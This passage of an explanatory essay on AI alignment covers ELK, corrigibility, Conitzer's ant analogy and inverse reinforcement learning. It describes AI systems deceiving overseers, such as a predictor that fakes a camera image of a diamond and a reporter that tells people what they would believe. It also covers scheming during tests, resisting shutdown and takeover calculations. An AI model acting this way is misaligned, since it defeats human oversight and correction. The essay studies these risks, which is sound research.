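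Wentworth mostly expects the natural abstraction hypothesis to hold, in which case the translations are short and those plans become possible again. But he accepts that Yudkowsky's pessimism would be justified if the hypothesis failed. Yudkowsky guessed that more of their disagreement lay elsewhere. He doubts that current methods can reliably make an AI aim at what a translation picks out, even if a fairly short translation exists at the time of training. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, so the two are closer than the summary suggests. Both think shared concepts would make it possible to specify a goal, but that someone would still have to find a way to give an AI that goal.

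### Understanding a concept and aiming at it

One reply is that a highly capable system would understand human concepts anyway, because it would have read most of what people have written and would need to predict what they do. In the comments on *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that an advanced AI would probably know very well what people mean by their words, and even what a wiser version of them would want the words to mean. If so, people could locate a concept inside the system by describing it in English.

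Wentworth answered with the example of an AI that is rewarded in training for getting a person to press a button. The person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. Even if the AI understands perfectly what the person wants, it will be willing to supply a design with harmful side effects, as long as the person is unlikely to notice them before pressing the button. The AI may contain a representation of what the person meant, but nothing in its training directs it towards that representation.

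Ngo accepted this but thought it was a different problem. Suppose someone talks to an alien until they fully agree about what human happiness is, but the alien still doesn't care about it. Calling this a failure to point at happiness seems odd, since both know exactly what they are talking about. Ngo would call it a problem of motivation. Wentworth replied that any method of motivating the alien, whether by commands, rewards or surgery on its neurons, needs a specification precise enough to pick out happiness and nothing else. They disagree partly about where to draw the line between the two problems, but someone building an AI would have to solve both.

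The participants also meant different things by "understand". Understanding a person could mean knowing which things in the world their words refer to, or only being very good at predicting what they will say and do. Let $V(s)$ be how good an outcome $s$ is by the person's standards, and $H(s)$ be how good the person would judge it to be after seeing what they can of it. A system can predict $H$ perfectly and still have a goal that matches $V$, matches $H$, or is unrelated to both. If its goal is $H$, it will conceal any bad outcome that is easier to conceal than to prevent.

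In a later discussion, Wentworth described an extreme case in which a system models the whole world as quantum fields. If it were given an exam question, it could simulate the examiner as a physical system and produce whatever marks on paper the examiner would accept as correct. It would pass any test of human concepts without using those concepts. A critic replied that people could still use such a system by telling it, for example, to run a company in ways they would accept after long deliberation.

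While a person is there to accept or reject things, their verdicts keep the system's idea of acceptance in line with their own. When no one is there, the system has to rely on whatever represented the person in its own model, which might be a pattern of sound waves in one part of a room. Another critic suggested that someone could always be present, and that a system that had learned to extract people's opinions from its simulation would have had a lot of practice at it. Both suggestions have some force, but people can't watch everything a widely used system does, and someone who sees only the log gains little from being present.

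Nobody expects a real system to simulate quantum fields, and defenders of the example offered it as a worst case. A language model is in a much better position because it learned human concepts while learning to predict human text. But its training rewards it according to people's judgments of its answers, so it could learn to pursue either favorable judgments or the things those judgments are about.

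### Questions whose answers nobody can check

If a system knows whether an outcome is really good, people could ask it, but they would need to know whether to believe the answer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the term *inaccessible information* for facts that a system may have learned but that people can't easily get from it. A fact is accessible if someone can check it, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right also supplies it. What Alice will say next is accessible, because people can wait and listen, but what she is thinking may not be. Similarly, the balance on a bank statement is accessible, but how much of that money the customer could actually spend may not be.

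*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of observations, and it learns to predict the planets' positions many days ahead. They can check every prediction against the sky. If the network has also learned something equivalent to the law of gravity, they have no similar way to check its output about gravity, and they may not know what to ask.

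*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, turned this into a specific technical problem. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's *predictor* takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video they rate highest. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might place a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief removes the real one. The predictor must in some sense have represented the trick, since it correctly predicted what the camera would show.

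Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second component, the *reporter*, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* works out from the predictor's own model where the diamond is. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. The person is right in every training case, so the two give the same answers there. They disagree only when something fools the person, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

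As in the orchard, more data of the same kind would not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, and labeling mistakes would favor the simulator. If people mislabel 1% of the training cases, training penalizes the direct translator on those cases but not a good enough human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues consider the obvious remedies and look for a case where each one fails. More cameras help, but a sufficiently capable system may fool them all. One person could operate the vault, try to trick a second person, and then supply the true answers. This penalises a reporter that imitates the second person, but not one that imitates the best reasoning anyone could do with human concepts. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody knows. Other AI systems could help people learn the physics, but training a network may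 find useful patterns much faster than anyone can explain them, so human understanding could lag behind.

A preference for simple reporters has the same weakness here as it had in the orchard. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, whose size is fixed, while a direct translator needs a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, which can grow as the predictor becomes more elaborate. At some point the dictionary is longer than the model of a person, and a preference for simplicity then wrongly selects the human simulator. Wentworth and Yudkowsky's disagreement about the length of the translation therefore matters in practice. *ARC's first technical report*, in which the Alignment Research Center announced the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

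Christiano and colleagues found it more promising to penalise slow reporters. A human simulator has to work out from the video what a person would believe, whereas a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that a well-chosen set of training questions would give the direct translator a lasting advantage. The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for further ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so one could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could earn that reward by responding to some other difference between the two worlds instead of the diamond.

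These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues were looking for methods that would work in the worst case, and they thought it plausible that an ordinary reporter, trained on easy questions, would answer harder ones honestly. But nobody could confirm this by checking the answers, because the cases that matter are the ones in which people can't find out the truth for themselves. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved.

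Christiano and colleagues also restricted themselves to questions with clear answers in human terms, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A direct translator can answer these. But if the predictor favours a plan because of an alien concept, an honest reporter may have no accurate way to explain what is good about the plan that a person could understand. The nearest familiar description would be partly false, and a list of numbers would be true but useless to the person who asked.

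## Choices beyond human concepts and how much difference is safe

Even an honest system may favour a plan for reasons that no human concept captures. People would then have to decide in advance what it may do with options they can't imagine. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, so the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, uses an analogy. He supposes that ants had somehow made humans serve them, and asks which instructions, if obeyed, would have turned out well by the ants' own standards.

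### Seven ways to serve ants

Conitzer tells the story in seven short memoirs by ant-serving humans. The first humans have only immediate tasks. They build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters, and they do both far better than ants could. But they never study the world, so when ants start dying in large numbers without an obvious cause, they don't know what to do, or even whether they should do anything.

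In the second memoir, the humans are rewarded with deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater. They are free to invent new methods, and they end up farming anteaters across much of the land, releasing them beside ant colonies and then spearing them, in some cases after the anteaters have eaten a lot of ants. In the many stories about AI systems that exploit a badly chosen reward, readers can usually see what went wrong, but Conitzer points out that the ants couldn't understand the idea of an anteater farm even afterwards.

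The ants could prevent such schemes by limiting the humans to set tasks. In the third memoir, the humans may study in their spare time, and they identify the fungus that is killing the colonies, but they go on building bridges and spearing anteaters as before. In the fourth, they may only give advice. They tell the ants where food and predators are, though some ants still can't escape the predators. They cannot explain infectious disease to the ants, so the fungus spreads. Conitzer compares this arrangement to proposals for AI that only answers questions.

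The humans in the fifth memoir are allowed to act on their own theories as long as the ants could recognise each action. They can steer an infected ant away from the colony. Antifungals are too far beyond anything ants understand, so the humans can't use them, and many colonies eventually collapse.

The sixth set of instructions protects certain concepts, so humans may not alter the ants' hills or surroundings but may do anything else to keep the ants safe. Humans cover Mars with laboratories and plan to move the Earth as the sun changes. The ants survive, and Conitzer allows that some people might find this acceptable, but he is uneasy about devoting the universe to guarding one species on one planet. The rule also prevents the ants from living on other planets in slightly different hills, which they might have liked.

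In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. A council studies the ants' behaviour and decides, after much disagreement, that some of them would like to travel at close to the speed of light and watch other colonies develop quickly. There may be no right answer, since ants that could understand the offer would be very different creatures. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own theory of what is good for ants.

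Conitzer concludes that none of these approaches is completely satisfactory for an AI that is to people roughly what people are to ants. He doesn't claim that his list is complete or that the problem is hopeless. His conclusion assumes that AI can become that intelligent and that people keep roughly the brains they have now. It also assumes that success means doing what the ants want, as defined by their own concepts, rather than what humans think is good for them.

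### How far people resemble the ants

Unlike ants, people have language, science and instruments, and they can ask an AI to explain things. Conitzer considers the objection that these could keep expanding human understanding until it covered everything important. He finds this fairly plausible but doubts that anyone can be confident of it. He points to quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively a century after its discovery. But physicists can still use quantum mechanics to predict experiments and design electronics, and someone who has to approve or reject a plan may not need more understanding than that.

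People can also judge a treatment without knowing how it works. They could give the antifungal to half the colonies, leave the rest untreated, and count the survivors. Ants can't run such a trial, but doctors routinely do. A rule could therefore allow actions that people don't understand if the results pass a test they do understand. Such a rule would have permitted the antifungal, and a count of dead ants would have revealed the harm done by the anteater farms.

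These remedies work because the aim, keeping ants alive, is clear, even though the ants can't understand the methods. They don't help decide whether life at close to the speed of light would be good for an ant, because a trial needs an agreed measure of success. They also depend on accurate measurements, and a system that can put a picture of a diamond in front of a camera may be able to fake the results of a trial.

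### From strange drives to a worthless world

Conitzer's humans follow their instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would have no wish to follow anyone's. Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* breaks their argument into three premises:

1. AIs built with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training.
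2. What such an AI wants most is a world with almost no value by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over the world and reshape it to get what it wants most.

If all three are true, building superintelligence with such methods will produce a world that people would consider almost worthless.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first premise partly with the comparison to evolution and partly with the odd behaviour of current systems in unusual situations. Critics reply that such situations are rare. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would face them constantly, because it would keep inventing options that nobody had before, much as people invented ice cream.

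Yudkowsky and Soares support the second premise partly with a parable about intelligent aliens who care a great deal about the exact number of stones in their nests. A passage quoted in *iabied misc discussion thread* explains that most other species would not choose homes with a large prime number of stones, because there are so many other things to want. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is just as easy to predict that an AI's favourite world won't be one that people would like. They also don't expect an AI to keep people around for their usefulness. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

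Yudkowsky and Soares judge that world by more than human tastes. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say they would welcome a future full of strange alien civilisations, but they expect a superintelligence to prevent one. In a parable by Soares, an AI fills galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy drives left over from its training. The shows are complex and no two are alike, but nobody is there to enjoy them, and the AI has no feelings. *Losing the Future* describes a region of space where something harvests the energy of every star and nobody is happy about it.

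A mathematical argument also bears on the second premise. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a system will often push variables missing from its goal to extreme values. Suppose a robot divides 100 hectares into $x$ hectares of plum trees and $w$ hectares of wild meadow. The owner's satisfaction is $\sqrt{xw}$, which is 50 when the land is split evenly. If the robot's goal is $x$, it plants plum trees on every hectare and the owner's satisfaction falls to 0. Giving the meadow a small weight may not help, since the best plan for $x + 0.1w$ is still to plant every hectare. But if the goal is $\sqrt{x} + 0.1\sqrt{w}$, the robot leaves about one hectare of meadow, and the owner's satisfaction is about 9.9.

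The damage from a slightly wrong goal therefore depends on the goal's exact form and on how hard a system pursues it. Carlsmith considers the general arguments of this kind insufficient, and notes that they would also imply that slight differences between two people's values are disastrous. He still accepts the second premise for an AI that optimises the long-term future extremely hard.

### Refusing harmful actions without sharing human ends

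Carlsmith, who joined the AI company Anthropic after writing the essay, also has some doubts about the first premise. Models learn human concepts early in training, and he thinks people who treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. But in his main reply, he grants that AI motives will be strange. He thinks this shows only that people shouldn't build what Yudkowsky calls a *sovereign* AI, one trusted to optimise the future without accepting correction.

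Carlsmith would rather build *corrigible* AI, which follows instructions and doesn't resist correction or seize power. Sharing human ends isn't enough to make an AI corrigible. Even one with perfect values could still have reason to take over and refuse to be shut down, because it might do more good in charge.

Corrigibility depends instead on which actions the AI refuses. Carlsmith compares this to a person who refuses to lie today even if this will lead them to tell five lies later. Such a person isn't trying to minimise lying in the world, or even their own lying. An AI could similarly reject any plan that involves resisting shutdown, whatever else the plan would achieve.

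The concepts behind these refusals may not have to match human ones exactly. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If the first AI is safe because it won't lie its way to power, the second may be safe too. The two concepts need to agree in the dangerous situations the AI will meet. Even where they disagree, the second AI might behave oddly without trying to seize power. People also disagree about what counts as honest in unusual cases and still trust one another.

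Image classifiers offer some support, since they use patterns that people miss yet label new pictures of cats well enough to be useful. Searching for the picture that a classifier scores as most catlike is a much harder test of its concept, because the search will exploit any flaw. Carlsmith thinks refusing is more like labelling, because the AI has to recognise a forbidden action and rule it out but doesn't have to find the most honest action possible.

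He also questions the third premise, which treats taking over the world as practically free, so that even a slight desire for power would be enough. Suppose an AI prefers a successful takeover to its best permitted option by an amount $A$, and prefers that option to a failed takeover by $F$. If it has an aversion $I$ to the attempt itself and a probability $p$ of success, a simple model says it will try only if

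$$pA - (1-p)F > I .$$

With $A = F = 10$ and $I = 5$, the left side is 2 when $p$ is 0.6 and 9 when $p$ is 0.95, so only the AI with $p = 0.95$ tries. Carlsmith hopes people can limit the opportunities of moderately advanced systems and use them to help make later systems safe.

In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith said that the pessimists lack an argument for the "fragility of corrigibility". They have argued that a slightly wrong goal leads to a worthless future, but they have not shown that slightly wrong standards for refusing actions lead to catastrophe.

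### Where refusal can fail

Carlsmith's main reservation about strange motives is that they make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. People can guess how human honesty applies to an unfamiliar case, but for schmonesty they have to extrapolate from tests. If the concept depends on a feature that nobody can perceive, people may not even know which situations are new in the relevant way. For example, an AI might recognise shutdown orders by a habit of phrasing that its operators have never noticed, and ignore an order from someone who writes differently.

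An AI may also look for ways around its own refusals. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and each refusal makes that harder. An AI that won't lie might look for a way to gain power that it doesn't count as lying. Suppose its standard mistakenly allows one harmful plan in a thousand. If the AI considers a thousand unrelated harmful plans, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. An error rate that is fine for sorting photographs may therefore be far too high for a system that searches through many plans. Human concepts of honesty have loopholes too, so an AI with familiar motives would still have this problem.

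An AI's refusals must also be the right strength. If its aversion to lying is too weak, a large enough gain will outweigh it. If the aversion is absolute, the AI may become so preoccupied with the slightest risk of lying that it is useless.

Carlsmith is also very worried about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during tests so that it can pursue another goal later. A reader of the essay points out that an AI that wanted only reward would behave well as long as it couldn't escape human control, so good behaviour so far is weak evidence. Carlsmith suggests increasing an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to seize power, then testing it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. Fewer things then change at once, but the tests can still mislead if the AI is already scheming. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives in systems smarter than people, and wants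 early AI systems to help find an alternative.

A list of forbidden actions omits those that nobody has thought of, but a rule that allows only recognisable actions would forbid the antifungal in Conitzer's ant example. Carlsmith suggests that people might instruct an AI to behave corrigibly, which would cover cases they hadn't listed. This would work only if the AI's concept of corrigibility still gave acceptable results when applied to options people cannot imagine. His optimism is mostly about systems of intermediate ability, for which this condition is easier to meet.

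### Values that only other minds could appreciate

A goal that humans can't understand might still be good. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) suggests that some extremely valuable ways of living may be open only to minds unlike present human ones. Just as chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions or philosophy, people may be unable to form a realistic idea of what a greatly enhanced mind would care about. Such a mind could have new senses, and Bostrom sees no fundamental obstacle to giving people infrared vision.

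He means that the obstacle is a lack of brainpower, like the one that stops people from picturing a 200-dimensional sphere or remembering every book in the Library of Congress. He doesn't assume that these minds would have concepts that no finite sentence could express.

Bostrom argues that values nobody can yet appreciate could already be human values, because of how people are now disposed to respond. He uses a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, on which something is a value for a person if they would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Someone who has never heard music might meet this condition for music.

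Bostrom's argument doesn't support letting an AI pursue whatever strange goal it has. He wants people to explore these ways of living for themselves, gradually and by choice, and he treats avoiding human extinction as non-negotiable. He also argues that it would be wrong to kill the existing population and replace it, even with very similar people. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, rejects Bostrom's case that enhanced life would be better than human life is now. But Lewis's theory requires only that some values might be out of reach, a much weaker claim. Even if such values exist, an incomprehensible goal that an AI acquired in training is not especially likely to be one of them.

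### Reasons to accept an unfamiliar value

Suppose an AI recommends that people give up something they care about for something they can't understand. On Lewis's theory, the AI is right if they would want to want the new thing once they were fully acquainted with it. But people can't check this in advance, and they would have to take the AI's prediction of their reaction on trust too. Becoming acquainted with the new thing might also change people so much that their later approval would be weak evidence of what they want now. Conitzer's council faced the same difficulty with the ants.

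Gradual exploration would help. Volunteers could gain one new sense at a time, keep their existing abilities and tell others whether the change was worthwhile. Conitzer assumes that people keep their present brains, so his pessimism doesn't apply to this approach.

People might also become less confident in the values they already have. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments meant to have this effect. In an example Dale and Saad adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia learns that a pill gave them this belief. It could still be true, but they no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to *evolutionary debunking arguments*, natural selection likewise shaped human values regardless of whether they were correct. Some of these arguments apply to particular values, such as selfishness,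 retribution or favouring one's own species, and others to morality as a whole. Dale and Saad call the arguments extremely controversial, and consider the most sweeping ones arguably the least plausible.

Such an argument could lead people to take unfamiliar values more seriously, but it wouldn't help them choose among those values. Suppose someone is 99% confident in familiar values and divides the other 1% equally among a thousand unfamiliar alternatives. If a debunking argument halves their confidence in the familiar values, each alternative still gets only about 0.05%.

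The same reasoning applies to an AI's values. The plum robot came to like ultraviolet brightness because brightness predicted reward during training, which explains the liking whether or not brightness is worth anything. Dale and Saad add that an AI that responds to debunking arguments might reject the values people tried to give it, since it would know that humans often influence others' values in ways unrelated to truth.

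What counts as a good reason also depends on whether moral facts are independent of anyone's attitudes. Conitzer suggests that if they are, a superintelligent AI may be more likely than people to discover them. He asks whether people would accept the result if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a particular kind of lizard. If moral facts depend on human attitudes, as the philosopher Sharon Street holds, people have reason to accept an unfamiliar value only if their own attitudes would lead them to it. This requirement is close to Lewis's condition. Dale and Saad warn that even on a view like Street's, debunking arguments may still threaten particular moral beliefs.

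Given this uncertainty, they recommend that AIs err on the side of changing their values too little in response to such arguments, and that people remain able to correct the AIs. Almost any powerful AI could become dangerous if it changed its values without justification, and a justified change would not make a dangerous AI safe.

They also propose a "parliament" of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. As a test, they suggest giving three versions of the language model GPT-4 different moral theories and fabricated evidence that no moral fact supports the human belief that early death is bad. The three would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes against the killing.

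The proposal depends on the members making different mistakes, but three versions of one model may make the same ones. Separately trained image classifiers can rely on many of the same faint patterns, and models with a common origin are likely to share even more of them. If all three members relied on the same misleading feature, they could reach a unanimous decision for a reason no human could detect.

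## Recognising such a goal from behaviour

People watching a system's behaviour might notice a goal that depends on something they can't perceive, but only if they first recognise that the system has a goal. An old argument in the philosophy of language suggests that a goal too foreign to interpret would not look like a goal at all.

### Whether an untranslatable goal makes sense

The argument comes from Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. His target was the idea that people or cultures could have systems of concepts so different that nobody could translate between them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

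1. Having a system of concepts goes with having a language, so two systems differ only if their languages can't be translated into each other.
2. To recognise a foreign system without translating it, people would need some other sign, such as that it fits reality or experience.
3. A set of sentences that fits all the possible evidence is simply true. A foreign system would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable".
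4. The best account of truth, from the logician Alfred Tarski, relies on translation. A theory of truth for German has to yield statements like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German sentence.
5. Nobody therefore understands what it would be for sentences to be true but untranslatable.

Adding an interpreter doesn't help. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians say they can translate Plutonian, which no English speaker can translate. Davidson asks how English speakers would know that the Saturnians were really translating. They would have to rely on their own translation of what the Saturnians said, and might begin to doubt that translation. People who ask one AI to explain another AI's goals could face the same difficulty.

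Thomas Nagel used his example of people who could never understand general relativity to reply to Davidson that what exists doesn't depend on what people can conceive. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds the reply incomplete because Nagel never addresses the step in Davidson's argument that relies on Tarski. He also thinks Davidson can accept much of what Nagel wants. A child who knows the rules of chess may be unable to follow an explanation of how a player could have forced checkmate in four moves, even though it uses only concepts the child has, such as kings and moves. Davidson can likewise hold that any human language could express every truth, while allowing that some truths are too hard for any human to understand. A goal made up of forty thousand weighted pixel comparisons would be too hard to understand in the same way, although every part of its description is in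 plain terms.

Davidson's argument also applies less directly to goals than to languages. Goals aren't true or false, so the step about truth has no obvious counterpart for a robot that never speaks. His point about evidence still applies. An interpreter has to work out what someone believes and what their words mean at the same time, and can start only by assuming that the person is right about most things, which Davidson calls *charity*. Someone watching a robot similarly has to work out its beliefs and goals together. If nobody could make sense of anything it did, nobody would have grounds to call it an agent rather than a complicated physical process. Nagel's reply still applies here, because people's failure to recognise an agent would not prove that there wasn't one.

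The plum-picking robot is a much easier case. It opens gates, avoids ladders and carries crates, and only its choice of what to pack is puzzling. Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally, because people can understand the failure when they can translate what surrounds it. So it makes sense to say that a robot has a goal nobody can state, as long as people understand most of its other behaviour.

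A practical problem with interpreting behaviour charitably is that an observer may not think of the goal that would make the behaviour correct. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails by and a companion calls it a yawl, a similar kind of boat. The companion may have misidentified the boat, but if they have good eyesight and a clear view, they more likely use the word differently. Similarly, when a robot meant to pack ripe plums packs an unripe one, it may have misjudged ripeness, or it may have correctly judged something else, such as how the plum reflects ultraviolet light. An inspector who has never thought of ultraviolet light will consider only the first explanation.

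### Goals as patterns in behaviour

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the *intentional stance*, which means treating something as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. He argues that if this reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

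This seems to count too many things as having goals. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because everyone already knew it would not move, so attributing the desire to it adds no predictive power.

Dennett also argues that goals are more than an observer's interpretation. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle could predict a stockbroker's finger movements as he phoned in an order for 500 shares, without considering what he wanted. But they would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

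Dennett (1991) proposes in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A goal could therefore be real even if nobody can state it.

Suppose the robot makes 100 choices, each between two plums. A complete list takes 100 bits. An inspector who knows that the robot takes the riper-looking plum nine times out of ten can record the same choices in about 47 bits, which identify the exceptions. Someone who knew the feature the robot followed wouldn't have to record any exceptions, but would have to describe the feature. If that took forty thousand weights of 8 bits each, the description would need 320,000 bits and save only 0.47 bits per choice, so it would make the whole record shorter only after about 680,000 choices. A widely used AI system could make that many choices in a day, though a robot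 in one orchard might never do so.

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and budgets for errors, while Brown finds a further pattern in what Jones dismisses as noise. Brown makes fewer errors but works harder, and Jones may get just as rich. According to Dennett, both patterns are real. He adds that two interpretations of a person could predict her behaviour equally well overall and still disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself, and that no deeper fact would settle which set of beliefs is really hers.

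This conclusion doesn't excuse the inspector, because the unseen feature predicts every choice the robot makes, while ripeness predicts only nine in ten. Jones's method is sensible when errors do little harm, but the exceptions in an AI system's behaviour could include the cases that matter most.

### Working back from choices to rewards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a calculation that starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Engineers usually use it to let robots learn from people, but they could also use it to study a robot's goals.

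The observer lists the features that might matter, $\phi$, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $R = w \cdot \phi$. A common further assumption is that the agent chooses option $a$ over option $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[R(a) - R(b)]}}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At zero the agent chooses at random, and at high values it almost never errs. The observer looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

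When inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour by weighting a fixed list of features, it can't give weight to a feature that isn't on the list. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats an incomplete list as a separate problem, in which the learner must find the missing features as well as the reward. A human observer can hardly find a missing feature that left no trace in anything people recorded.

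In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) examined what an observer can learn from an agent's behaviour without perceiving all the features that determine the agent's reward. In their simplest example, an agent moves along a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the observer can tell only whether the agent is in the middle cell. Averaged over starting points, an agent that heads right to collect as much reward as possible spends the same time in the middle cell as one that heads left to collect as little as possible, so the observer can't tell the best possible behaviour from the worst.

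For the general case, let $w$ be the agent's true weights, scaled to length one, and let the matrix $A$ turn the true features into the ones the observer sees. Haug and colleagues define the *teaching risk* as

$$\rho = \max_{\,A v = 0,\ \lVert v \rVert \le 1} \, w \cdot v ,$$

which is the length of the part of $w$ that the observer can't see. If the robot puts a weight of 0.6 on how ripe a plum looks and 0.8 on its ultraviolet brightness, and the inspector sees only ripeness, then $\rho = 0.8$.

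Haug and colleagues prove, under a technical assumption about the range of possible behaviour, that whenever $\rho$ is above zero, an agent that pursues its goal perfectly will fall short of the best behaviour for every reward the observer can write down. The agent will look to the observer like a somewhat incompetent agent with a different goal. They also prove that for some such reward, the apparent shortfall is at most a constant times $\rho/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This factor is 1.33 when $\rho = 0.8$, but only about 0.1 when $\rho = 0.1$. If the unseen feature is only a small part of the goal, the agent will therefore seem to pursue a familiar goal almost perfectly.

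An observer sometimes gets a warning that it is missing a feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes experiments in which people showed a robot how to keep away from a person's body, but the robot had no feature for that. When no reward it could express explained the demonstrations well, its confidence was low. But when keeping away from the person also meant keeping away from a laptop, the robot inferred that it should avoid the laptop, and its confidence grew as it received more demonstrations that fitted this inference. Rane and colleagues found similarly confident errors in an observer that ignored what a walker knew.

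### A hundred choices between plums

The robot in the orchard can mislead an inspector in the same way. Suppose it always takes the plum that is brighter in ultraviolet, and in 90 of 100 pairs this is also the riper-looking one. The two plums in each pair differ in apparent ripeness by about the same amount, so the inspector's model comes down to a single error rate. The best fit is an error rate of 10%, and the logarithm of the probability of the recorded choices is then

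$$90 \ln 0.9 + 10 \ln 0.1 \approx -32.5 .$$

If the robot had chosen at random, the log-likelihood of its choices would be $100 \ln 0.5 \approx -69.3$. The choices are therefore about $10^{16}$ times more probable if the robot wants ripe plums and sometimes makes mistakes than if it chooses at random. The inspector has no reason to look further, because a robot that picks the riper plum nine times out of ten is doing a decent job and everyone expects a few mistakes.

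The inspector could discover the error, without knowing that ultraviolet light exists, by presenting the same 100 pairs again. If the robot slipped at random, about one of its ten original mistakes should recur, and about nine new ones should appear. Instead, all ten recur and there are no new ones. Random slips would produce exactly this result about once in 130 trillion attempts. Even if the robot repeated only five of the ten mistakes, random slips would produce at least that many repeats only about once in 600 attempts.

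A program with no randomness always responds identically to identical input, whatever its goal, so the inspector should change details that ought not to matter, such as which plum is on the left or where the camera is. If the mistakes still involve the same plums, they probably depend on something about those plums.

Standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning miss this clue when they treat errors as random and independent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single $\beta$ with a separate value for each feature, so a learner can recognise that someone attended closely to one feature and hardly at all to another. The method takes its list of candidate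 features as given, so it would help the inspector only if that list already included ultraviolet brightness.

### What an agent wants and how well it pursues it

An apparent mistake that keeps recurring is not a random slip, but it could still be a systematic error. The robot might want ripe plums and consistently misjudge these ten plums. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never settle whether an agent has a different goal or is making systematic errors, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

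An agent can be described by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the agent's skills and biases. An explanation fits the observed behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. The following explanations all fit the robot's hundred choices and every replay of them.

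| What the robot wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Plums that are bright in ultraviolet | Takes the plum it wants more |
| Ripe plums | Takes the plum it judges riper, but misjudges ten pairs |
| Plums that are dull in ultraviolet | Takes the plum it wants less |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of responses |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour doesn't help identify its goal. A short program can turn a full description of the behaviour into "it does this whatever the reward", or into "its only desire is to do exactly this", so these empty explanations are among the simplest available. Reversing both the reward and the planner (the process that turns a reward into behaviour) also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. The result assumes a reasonable programming language,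 because a contrived one could make any explanation short.

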